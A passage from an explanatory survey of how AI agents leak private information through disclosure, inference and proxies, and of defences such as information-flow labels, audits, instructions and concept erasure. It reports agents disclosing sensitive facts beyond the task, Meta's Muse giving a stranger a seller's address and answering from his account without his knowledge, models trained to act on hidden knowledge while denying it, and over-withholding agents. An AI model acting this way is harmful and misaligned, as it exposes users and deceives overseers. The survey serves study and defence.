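The attacker had a correct plan for what to ask, so the tests were close to a worst case. Sharing histories between agents gave the best balance between blocking attacks and allowing harmless tasks. It resembles query auditing across several databases, but it lets Rosa's heating agent learn what the taxi agent has disclosed. The defense may therefore give the agents themselves the combined information it is meant to protect.

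Leaks in long conversations can be concentrated in the first few turns. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), the share of conversations with a disclosure rose from 2% at the first turn to 32% by the twentieth, but 60.5% of the first disclosures came between turns one and three. Asking an agent to confirm something led to disclosure 25.9% of the time, compared with 0.9 to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. Someone who already suspects that Rosa has dialysis may only need to ask, "She's at the hospital on Fridays, isn't she?"

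Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues also measured how errors add up over a series of tasks. Agents without their defense avoided privacy violations in 68.1 to 89.5% of single tasks, but in only 13.0 to 52.9% of whole sequences. At those single-task rates, an agent would get through six independent tasks without a violation about 10 to 51% of the time. Most of the drop could therefore come from having more chances to make a mistake.

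An agent can leak clues through its web searches too. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) gave agents research tasks that mixed private company documents with public web pages. When the agent used one small model, an observer who saw only its searches recovered at least part of a private fact in 34.0% of tasks. Further training that penalized such leaks reduced this to 6.5%.

An assistant's replies can likewise imply a fact without stating it. *InferPriv* (2026) compares these replies with those the assistant gives when its memory contains no sensitive facts, much like the strict test for a censor. The replies leaked substantially more through implication than through direct statements.

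### Whether labels cover both kinds of leakage

In their June 2026 survey, Lahjouji and Colaco conclude that information-flow control is the only mechanism that covers both compositional leakage and inference across a session, and they recommend it to anyone who can adopt just one advanced control. They use "inference" for deducing an unseen fact from a single response, whereas compositional leakage requires two or more responses. They argue that labels suit compositional leakage because labels follow data along its whole path, but they don't give a similar argument for inference.

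In the billing example, labels can restrict how the agent uses an inference from one source. If the readings are labeled "billing only", the agent's conclusion that the family is away gets the same label, and software can then stop the agent from adding it to a marketing file. The software can't stop the agent from drawing that conclusion from a single load trace it is allowed to read, or from using it in its billing work. It also wouldn't stop the agent from telling a billing employee who is allowed to see the readings but has no need to know that the family is away.

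Labels also miss some combinations. Rosa's daughter is allowed to see both the heating records and the taxi bookings, so the labels let the assistant tell her about the dialysis. But Rosa might have shared those records for practical reasons and not want her daughter to know she is ill. The usual way of combining labels never excludes anyone who is allowed to see every source. Rosa could add a special rule for this pair of records, but she would have to foresee the danger, as with the Chinese Wall.

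The assistant could also reveal the secret in separate messages. On Monday it tells a neighbor which mornings the house is empty, and a week later it mentions the hospital taxi. If Rosa allows the neighbor to know each fact, both messages pass. Preventing this requires a record of what each recipient already knows, like a query auditor's log.

Keeping labels from one session to the next, as SPA does, doesn't solve the problem in Yang and colleagues' cases. Each record is harmless when the agent stores it, so nobody has a reason to give it a strict label.

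Lahjouji and Colaco's claim therefore holds mainly when a conclusion is being sent to someone who is not allowed to receive one of its sources. Their comparison of mechanisms also omits controlled query evaluation, whose censor can address both kinds of leakage if its model of the user is accurate.

### When everything becomes secret

Labels that only get stricter eventually leave an agent unable to do much. If Rosa's assistant reads a bank letter that only she may see, it can no longer tell the taxi firm that she is running ten minutes late. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which every piece of data carries the label "everything" and the labels are useless.

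In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how labels spread through groups of agents. In most of their experiments, each task had 20 tool calls, some of which introduced sensitive data, and labels were never removed. They measured the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran after the agent had received some.

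Labels spread least when agents could communicate directly, because a message that passes through other agents leaves its label on each of them. Adding agents also helped, but it increases the number of links to monitor, from 10 for five fully connected agents to 190 for twenty. Giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents reduced the spread further. Even with the best possible connections, labels still reached other calls. The simulation used no language models and didn't measure how many real tasks would fail.

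Hiding data from the planning model is another way to slow label creep. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) explains that FIDES and a similar system, CaMeL, put untrusted tool results into variables. Rosa's assistant could likewise give the instruction "send the time in variable A to the taxi firm" without reading the booking. This doesn't help if the assistant needs to know the time to decide what to do next.

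APPA can send a temporary copy of the agent to read sensitive or untrusted material. The copy returns only a fixed kind of answer, such as yes or no, and the system then discards what the copy read. When Kravchenko and colleagues removed this option for one model, the share of office tasks it completed fell from 88% to 56.5%.

Answers in a fixed format can still reveal a secret. For example, five yes-or-no answers about whether Rosa is free on each weekday morning would reveal her dialysis schedule. APPA therefore lets more people see a correctly formatted answer only if someone has approved that release in the policy.

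*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes softer labels that estimate how much information an output contains about each source. A message saying that Rosa is late would contain almost no information about her bank letter, so the assistant could send it. But even a small amount of information can be harmful, since a single yes or no can reveal whether she is on dialysis.

Gregory and colleagues conclude that agents also need declassification, a controlled way of relaxing labels. Whoever approves a release then faces the same problem as the censor. To decide whether Rosa's daughter may see the taxi bookings, they must know what else she has seen and what she could work out from it.

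## Making the agent itself respect limits

Developers also try to make the agent itself respect limits, instead of relying only on software that checks its messages. Most tests look at what an agent passes on, since that is easiest to observe. Fewer examine whether it has drawn a conclusion or used one.

### Scoring what agents pass on

A typical benchmark gives an agent private data and a task that needs only part of it, then scores what the agent sends. The scoring standard usually comes from contextual integrity, so whether sharing a fact is proper can depend on who receives it.

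*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models on 125 invented office tasks. In each, an employee asks an agent to write to a recipient such as a manager, a colleague or an outside company. The data usually contains four facts that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not get. A language model simulates the email, chat and calendar tools and mixes these facts into longer documents. A model then checks which of these facts the agent's message disclosed. These are the results for five of the nine models.

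| Model | Tasks with a violation | Sensitive facts disclosed | Needed facts conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.8% | 6.1% | 53.1% |
| GPT-4o | 21.3% | 8.8% | 87.4% |
| GPT-5 | 27.8% | 11.2% | 93.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | 31.1% | 14.6% | 96.2% |
| Grok-3 | 50.9% | 26.7% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 had the fewest violations, but it left out almost half of what recipients needed, so it probably did well on privacy by writing less. Differences of a few points mean little with only 125 tasks, especially since the judging model agreed with people 83 to 91% of the time.

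Those models date from 2024 and 2025. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones in AgentCIScope, a benchmark of 936 tasks. The agents use working versions of 11 applications, including Gmail, Slack and a calendar, filled with invented data. For each task, the researchers list facts that certain recipients must not receive. They keep a fact only if a language model objects to its disclosure while playing three people with different attitudes to privacy, and if a privacy law also forbids it. They also check that the agent can do the task without the listed facts.

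In one task, a recruiter asked for an update on a job candidate. GPT-6 Astra found a sensitive background check and included details from it in its message to the hiring manager, who did not need them.

The results depended on the model and on the framework, the software that runs the model and connects it to its tools.

| Framework and model | Tasks completed | Leaked in one run | Leaked at least once in five runs |
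|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 97.1% | 32.5% | 46.0% |
| OpenClaw, GPT-6 Astra | 95.4% | 36.9% | 48.1% |
| OpenClaw, Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 43.6% | 58.0% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 95.4% | 79.3% | 96.4% |
| Google ADK, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 99.0% | 94.4% | 98.2% |

These rates are much higher than we should expect in ordinary office work, because Guo and colleagues worded the tasks to tempt agents into saying too much, then kept only those on which another agent, based on GPT-5.6 Sol, had leaked something. The scores are better for comparing agents than for estimating how often an agent will leak a customer's data.

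The five runs also show that leaks tended to recur on the same tasks. If an agent leaked on a random 32.5% of tasks in each run, it would leak at least once in five runs on 86% of tasks. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code did so on 46%.

### Why agents disclose too much

Agents seem to recognize sensitive data partly by its form. On average, the agents in AgentCIScope leaked 17.1% of protected credit-card details and 29.4% of social security numbers, but 76.5% of booking details and 84.7% of personal preferences. This is a problem for preventing inferences, because they often start from ordinary details like bookings and preferences. In the earlier example, a taxi booking was one of the two clues from which Rosa's home assistant could work out that she has dialysis.

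The wording of a request also affects how often an agent commits violations. When Fu and colleagues had users ask GPT-5 to be thorough, violations rose. When users also listed places to look, without checking them for private material, the violation rate nearly doubled. Despite disclosing more, the agent conveyed slightly fewer of the facts that recipients needed.

Larger versions of GPT-4.1 disclosed more than smaller ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that small models often miss the sensitive details in long documents, and that large ones put the user's instructions ahead of unspoken social rules. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason reduced violations only slightly.

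In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) argue that capability and leakage are structurally linked in current agents. They tested seven open models in conversations between two agents, each holding one user's personal data. Models that shared more of the data a task required also shared more unnecessary data. Leakage rose up to threefold when conversations grew from one turn to six.

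But all seven models were fairly small and old, and AgentCIScope gives a reason to doubt that the link is unavoidable. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 97% and 95% of the tasks, but one leaked in about a third of them and the other in about four-fifths. Completing a task is a looser measure than conveying every needed fact, so some trade-off may remain, but similarly useful agents can differ greatly in how often they leak.

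Both office benchmarks check only for facts stated in the data. An agent could get a perfect score and still tell a manager something it had inferred, as agents did when they revealed an employee's job search in an expense report.

### A buyer at the door

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews technology, let Meta's agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal and gave the buyer Robb's home address. Within a day, a stranger was outside his house late at night, and Muse had answered "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb knew nothing about any of it (Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

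Muse disclosed a fact it already held rather than inferring one. *Meta AI Shares Seller's Address* (Kinchlow, 2026) describes it as the seller's pickup address. The task called for that address, since a buyer needs it to collect a keyboard, but the disclosure was wrong because Robb had not agreed to the visit.

A benchmark that sorts every fact into "needed" or "sensitive" would have trouble with this case, since the address was both. Contextual integrity can describe the mistake as breaking the condition that the buyer gets the address only after the seller has confirmed a time. A rule requiring the agent to ask before giving out an address would have prevented the visit without relying on the model's judgment.

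### Finding a stand-in inside a decision

An agent can also use a conclusion without telling anyone. Suppose an insurer forbids its agent to consider illness when setting premiums. A customer's file doesn't mention illness, but it includes electricity readings that show activity at night, which may serve as a proxy for illness.

In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues developed a test for this, which they call proxy use. They accept that nobody can take away a well-informed company's ability to infer things, so they ask that its systems "simulate ignorance" of the protected attribute, either by not inferring it or by not letting the inference affect decisions.

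The test splits a decision procedure into an intermediate calculation X and everything that follows. X counts as a proxy for the protected attribute Z if the two are closely associated, which Datta and colleagues measure as

d(X, Z) = 1 − [H(X | Z) + H(Z | X)] / H(X, Z).

H is entropy, the amount of uncertainty in bits. The result is 0 if X and Z are independent and 1 if each determines the other. The second quantity is influence, the chance that a person's outcome changes if the procedure replaces their value of X with that of a randomly chosen person. A procedure fails if some X exceeds the chosen limits on both quantities.

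Here is an invented example with 1,000 of the insurer's customers.

| | Active most nights | Quiet at night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Well | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The association between night activity and illness is 0.30. Half the customers in each cell of the table have a policy about to renew, and the agent marks a customer for a higher premium if the policy is about to renew and the customer is active most nights. Swapping in another person's night activity gives a different value 2 × 0.26 × 0.74 = 38% of the time, but this changes the agent's decision only for the half whose policies are about to renew. The influence of night activity on the decision is therefore 0.19.

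Suppose the agent also marks every quiet customer whose policy is *not* about to renew, and these extra marks expire before they cost anyone money. It has then marked half of each group, 100 of the 200 ill customers and 400 of the 800 well ones, so an auditor who saw only the marks would find that illness made no difference. Yet 90 of the 130 customers who will pay more are ill. The test still detects this because it is applied to the steps inside the procedure, where the association is still 0.30 and the influence has risen to 0.38. Datta and colleagues describe a retailer that similarly hides its targeting of pregnant customers by also sending advertisements for baby products to people who never look at them.

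Deleting the suspicious input does not reliably solve the problem. Datta and colleagues trained a model to predict income from census data and found that it relied on relationship status, a close proxy for marital status. When they removed that column and retrained, the new model contained a weaker proxy based on age, sex and investment losses. Their repair method replaces the calculation that produces the proxy with a constant, chosen to reduce accuracy the least.

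People still have to decide which proxies are acceptable. In a model that predicted which students needed help, short study time was a proxy for drinking alcohol. Datta and colleagues considered that use legitimate because study time obviously matters to grades.

The auditor needs access to the procedure's code and to data on who is actually ill, and an insurer may have good reason not to collect that data. The method can also miss a proxy made up of many weak signals, and Datta and colleagues left deep neural networks to future work. It is therefore better suited to an agent that writes its scoring rule as ordinary code than to one that reads a customer's file and sets a premium directly. To test the second kind of agent, an auditor could replace the night readings in the file with another customer's and see whether the premium changes. A change would show that the readings affected the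 premium, but not that the agent took them as a sign of illness.

### Checking actions against a purpose

Purpose limitation requires an auditor to decide what an action was for. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (2012), Tschantz, Datta and Wing argue that an action is for a purpose if it is part of a best possible plan for achieving that purpose and the plan has no useless steps.

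Their example is a physician who may share medical records only for treatment. He takes an X-ray and sends it for analysis to a private practice that he owns. The auditor models the situation as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probability of each result. The auditor also scores each action by how well it serves treatment, and multiplies the score by a factor γ for each step of delay so that later scores count for less.

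In the model, the X-ray has a 90% chance of being clear enough for the physician to diagnose the patient himself. A diagnosis scores 12. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, diagnosing at once is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, while sending the record away first reduces the value to 0.81 × 12 = 9.7. If the X-ray was clear and he sent the record anyway, he broke the rule, because no best plan for treatment includes that step.

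If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the physician's best way both to reach a diagnosis and to make money. The auditor can't tell which purpose he had, so this kind of audit can prove that he broke an "only for treatment" rule but not that he obeyed it. With a rule such as "not for profit", the auditor can prove that he obeyed it, if no best plan for profit would have included what he did, but can't prove that he broke it.

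An auditor could apply the same check to the supplier's billing agent. To explain a low bill for August, the agent has reason to look at that month's readings and perhaps the previous August's. Going through three years of readings and listing every week when the house was empty would not improve the explanation.

An agent's log is usually more complete than a physician's, and some agents write out a plan before they act. But agents take pointless steps by mistake. The model assumes perfect planning, so it overstates how strongly a useless query suggests a hidden purpose. The auditor also has to model the agent's whole working environment, which is much easier for billing than for a general-purpose assistant.

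The check also sees only actions, so it can't detect a conclusion that the agent draws silently.

### Instructions not to guess

Developers also train models to decline to guess sensitive traits. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report, describes this training for a model that can listen to speech. The model learned to refuse questions that can't be answered from a voice, such as how intelligent the speaker is, and to answer cautiously those that can, such as what accent the speaker has. It handled 60% of such questions correctly before the training and 84% in the released version.

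That test scores replies to direct questions, which an agent at work seldom gets. Nobody asks the billing agent whether a customer is ill, although inferring it may help the agent explain a bill. The experiment in *Profiling for Pennies* also showed that an instruction to refuse privacy-invading tasks may do almost nothing once the work is split into small clerical steps.

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) tested a narrower instruction on agents that remember earlier conversations. They gave each of 300 simulated users 24 attributes from real census records and had each user talk to a support agent in 80 sessions. They then measured how many attributes a model could infer from the agent's notes.

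Agents that consulted their memory ended up with more revealing notes than agents that didn't. For example, a user might mention changing shifts, and the agent would take this as given in a later session. The user would agree and add a detail, which the agent also noted. More than a third of replies from agents with memory carried forward something from an earlier session in this way.

When the agent was told not to state, assume or ask about the user's attributes unless the user raised them, leakage fell to about the level without memory. In the two models tested, replies were just as helpful and kept most of their continuity with earlier conversations. The instruction worked by changing the conversation and therefore what users went on to reveal, but it didn't stop a model from inferring attributes from what the notes still contained.

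Users could not protect themselves as easily. When a user declined to discuss health insurance, the model's next guess shifted towards "not insured", whether or not that was true. Correcting a wrong guess revealed the right answer. The user's refusal reveals the secret, just as a database's refusal does when it refuses only dangerous questions.

### Erasing an attribute from the model

A more direct approach removes the attribute from the model's internal state. A neural network represents its input as long lists of numbers. In 2023, Nora Belrose and colleagues published LEACE, which edits these numbers so that no linear predictor (one that only weights and adds them) can recover a chosen attribute.

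Call the list of numbers x and the attribute z, for example 1 for a household with an ill resident and 0 for one without. Belrose and colleagues proved that a linear predictor can do no better than give everybody the same probability exactly when both groups have the same average:

E[x | z = 1] = E[x | z = 0].

This holds for the error measures normally used to train such predictors. LEACE makes the averages equal with the edit

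x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − μ),

where μ is the overall average. W rescales the numbers so that they are uncorrelated and equally spread out, P picks out the directions in which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all the linear edits that achieve this, LEACE changes the numbers least.

Here is a tiny example with four households and two numbers for each.

| Household | Before | After |
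|---|---|---|
| Ill | (3, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Ill | (3, 2) | (2, 2) |
| Well | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Well | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

Before the edit, the first number reveals who is ill. Afterwards, both groups average (2, 1), and logistic regression, a standard linear method, can do no better than give every household a 50% chance of illness. But a rule that checks whether the second number is exactly 1 still separates the groups perfectly, because this is true of every well household and no ill ones.

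Language models are nonlinear, so their later layers could use a nonlinear rule to recover the erased attribute. They could also infer it again from other parts of the text. Belrose and colleagues therefore tried erasing the attribute at every layer, which removes its linear traces throughout the model but does not guarantee the removal of nonlinear ones. An agent could also recover the attribute by writing down intermediate steps and reading them back.

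Later methods also try to stop nonlinear predictors from recovering the erased attribute. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2025) presents such a method and tracks how much useful information is lost during erasure. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives limits on how much information any method can keep if it removes an attribute completely.

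As with data minimization, some loss is unavoidable when the task and the attribute depend on the same facts. The billing agent can't explain a low bill if a developer has erased every sign of low use in August. Erasure also requires someone to name the attribute in advance and supply examples of it.

### Unstated and unformed conclusions

Suppose the billing agent tells a customer only that her use was low in August. The reply would be the same whether the agent concluded that she was away and did not say so, or never considered why her use was low.

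Asking an agent what it has inferred is unreliable. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models to act on a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied having information about the user's sex. The researchers could often uncover the hidden information, sometimes by writing the first words of the model's answer and sometimes by examining its internal state. A model trained not to state a conclusion can therefore still act on it.

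Researchers usually measure what a model has inferred with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from the model's internal numbers. If a probe can predict from the billing agent's internal state that the family was away, that state contains the information in a readable form. This is limited evidence that the agent inferred the absence, because an agent that only stored the readings would carry the same information, and a powerful probe might compute the absence from them. It is better evidence that the model made the inference if a very simple probe succeeds on the agent's internal state but fails on the raw readings.

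Researchers can learn more by changing the internal state and watching what happens. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024) describes probes that read a chatbot's estimates of its user's age, sex, education and social class. Altering those estimates changed the chatbot's answers. A similar experiment could show whether an internal sign of absence affects the billing agent's decisions.

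A failed probe proves much less. In the example with four households, a linear probe would find nothing after the edit, even though the attribute would still be fully recoverable. A probe also tests only one attribute at one moment. An agent that hasn't inferred today whether the family is away can do so tomorrow if it still has the readings and somebody asks a different question.

Whether the agent has drawn a conclusion without stating it or hasn't drawn it at all therefore matters most when the agent is about to make a decision. If the supplier is worried that somebody will extract the conclusion later, an agent that hasn't drawn it yet is hardly safer than one that has.

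### What caution costs

An agent that withholds too much stops being useful. Fu and colleagues measured this by giving GPT-5 two kinds of instruction. One was to withhold sensitive information, and the other was to consider the roles of the sender and recipient and whether each fact suited those roles.

| Instruction | Tasks with a violation | Needed facts conveyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8% | 93.0% |
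| Withhold sensitive information | 21.3% | 81.0% |
| Consider roles and each fact | 22.1% | 84.9% |

Across 100 tasks in which the recipient needs four facts each time, the general instruction would prevent six or seven violations but leave out 48 more needed facts. The second instruction would prevent about six violations and leave out 33 more facts. Whether either instruction is worth using depends on which information leaks and which is left out. One disclosed medical record may do more harm than dozens of incomplete emails, but staff who keep getting incomplete emails may turn the protection off.

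Kaneko and colleagues found a similar tradeoff when they rewrote users' messages to hide personal attributes. This reduced leakage, but the agent lost nearly all the continuity that memory had given it. Changing the agent's replies instead protected users with a much smaller loss of continuity.

Developers can also train a model to judge the safety of its answer instead of the safety of the request. OpenAI used this approach for its GPT-5 models and reports that they were substantially more helpful than a model trained to refuse, and that their remaining safety failures were less severe. A billing agent trained this way could answer a customer's question about a low bill by saying that her electricity use fell on a Saturday in August and stayed low for two weeks. The agent would explain the bill correctly without saying anything about where she was.
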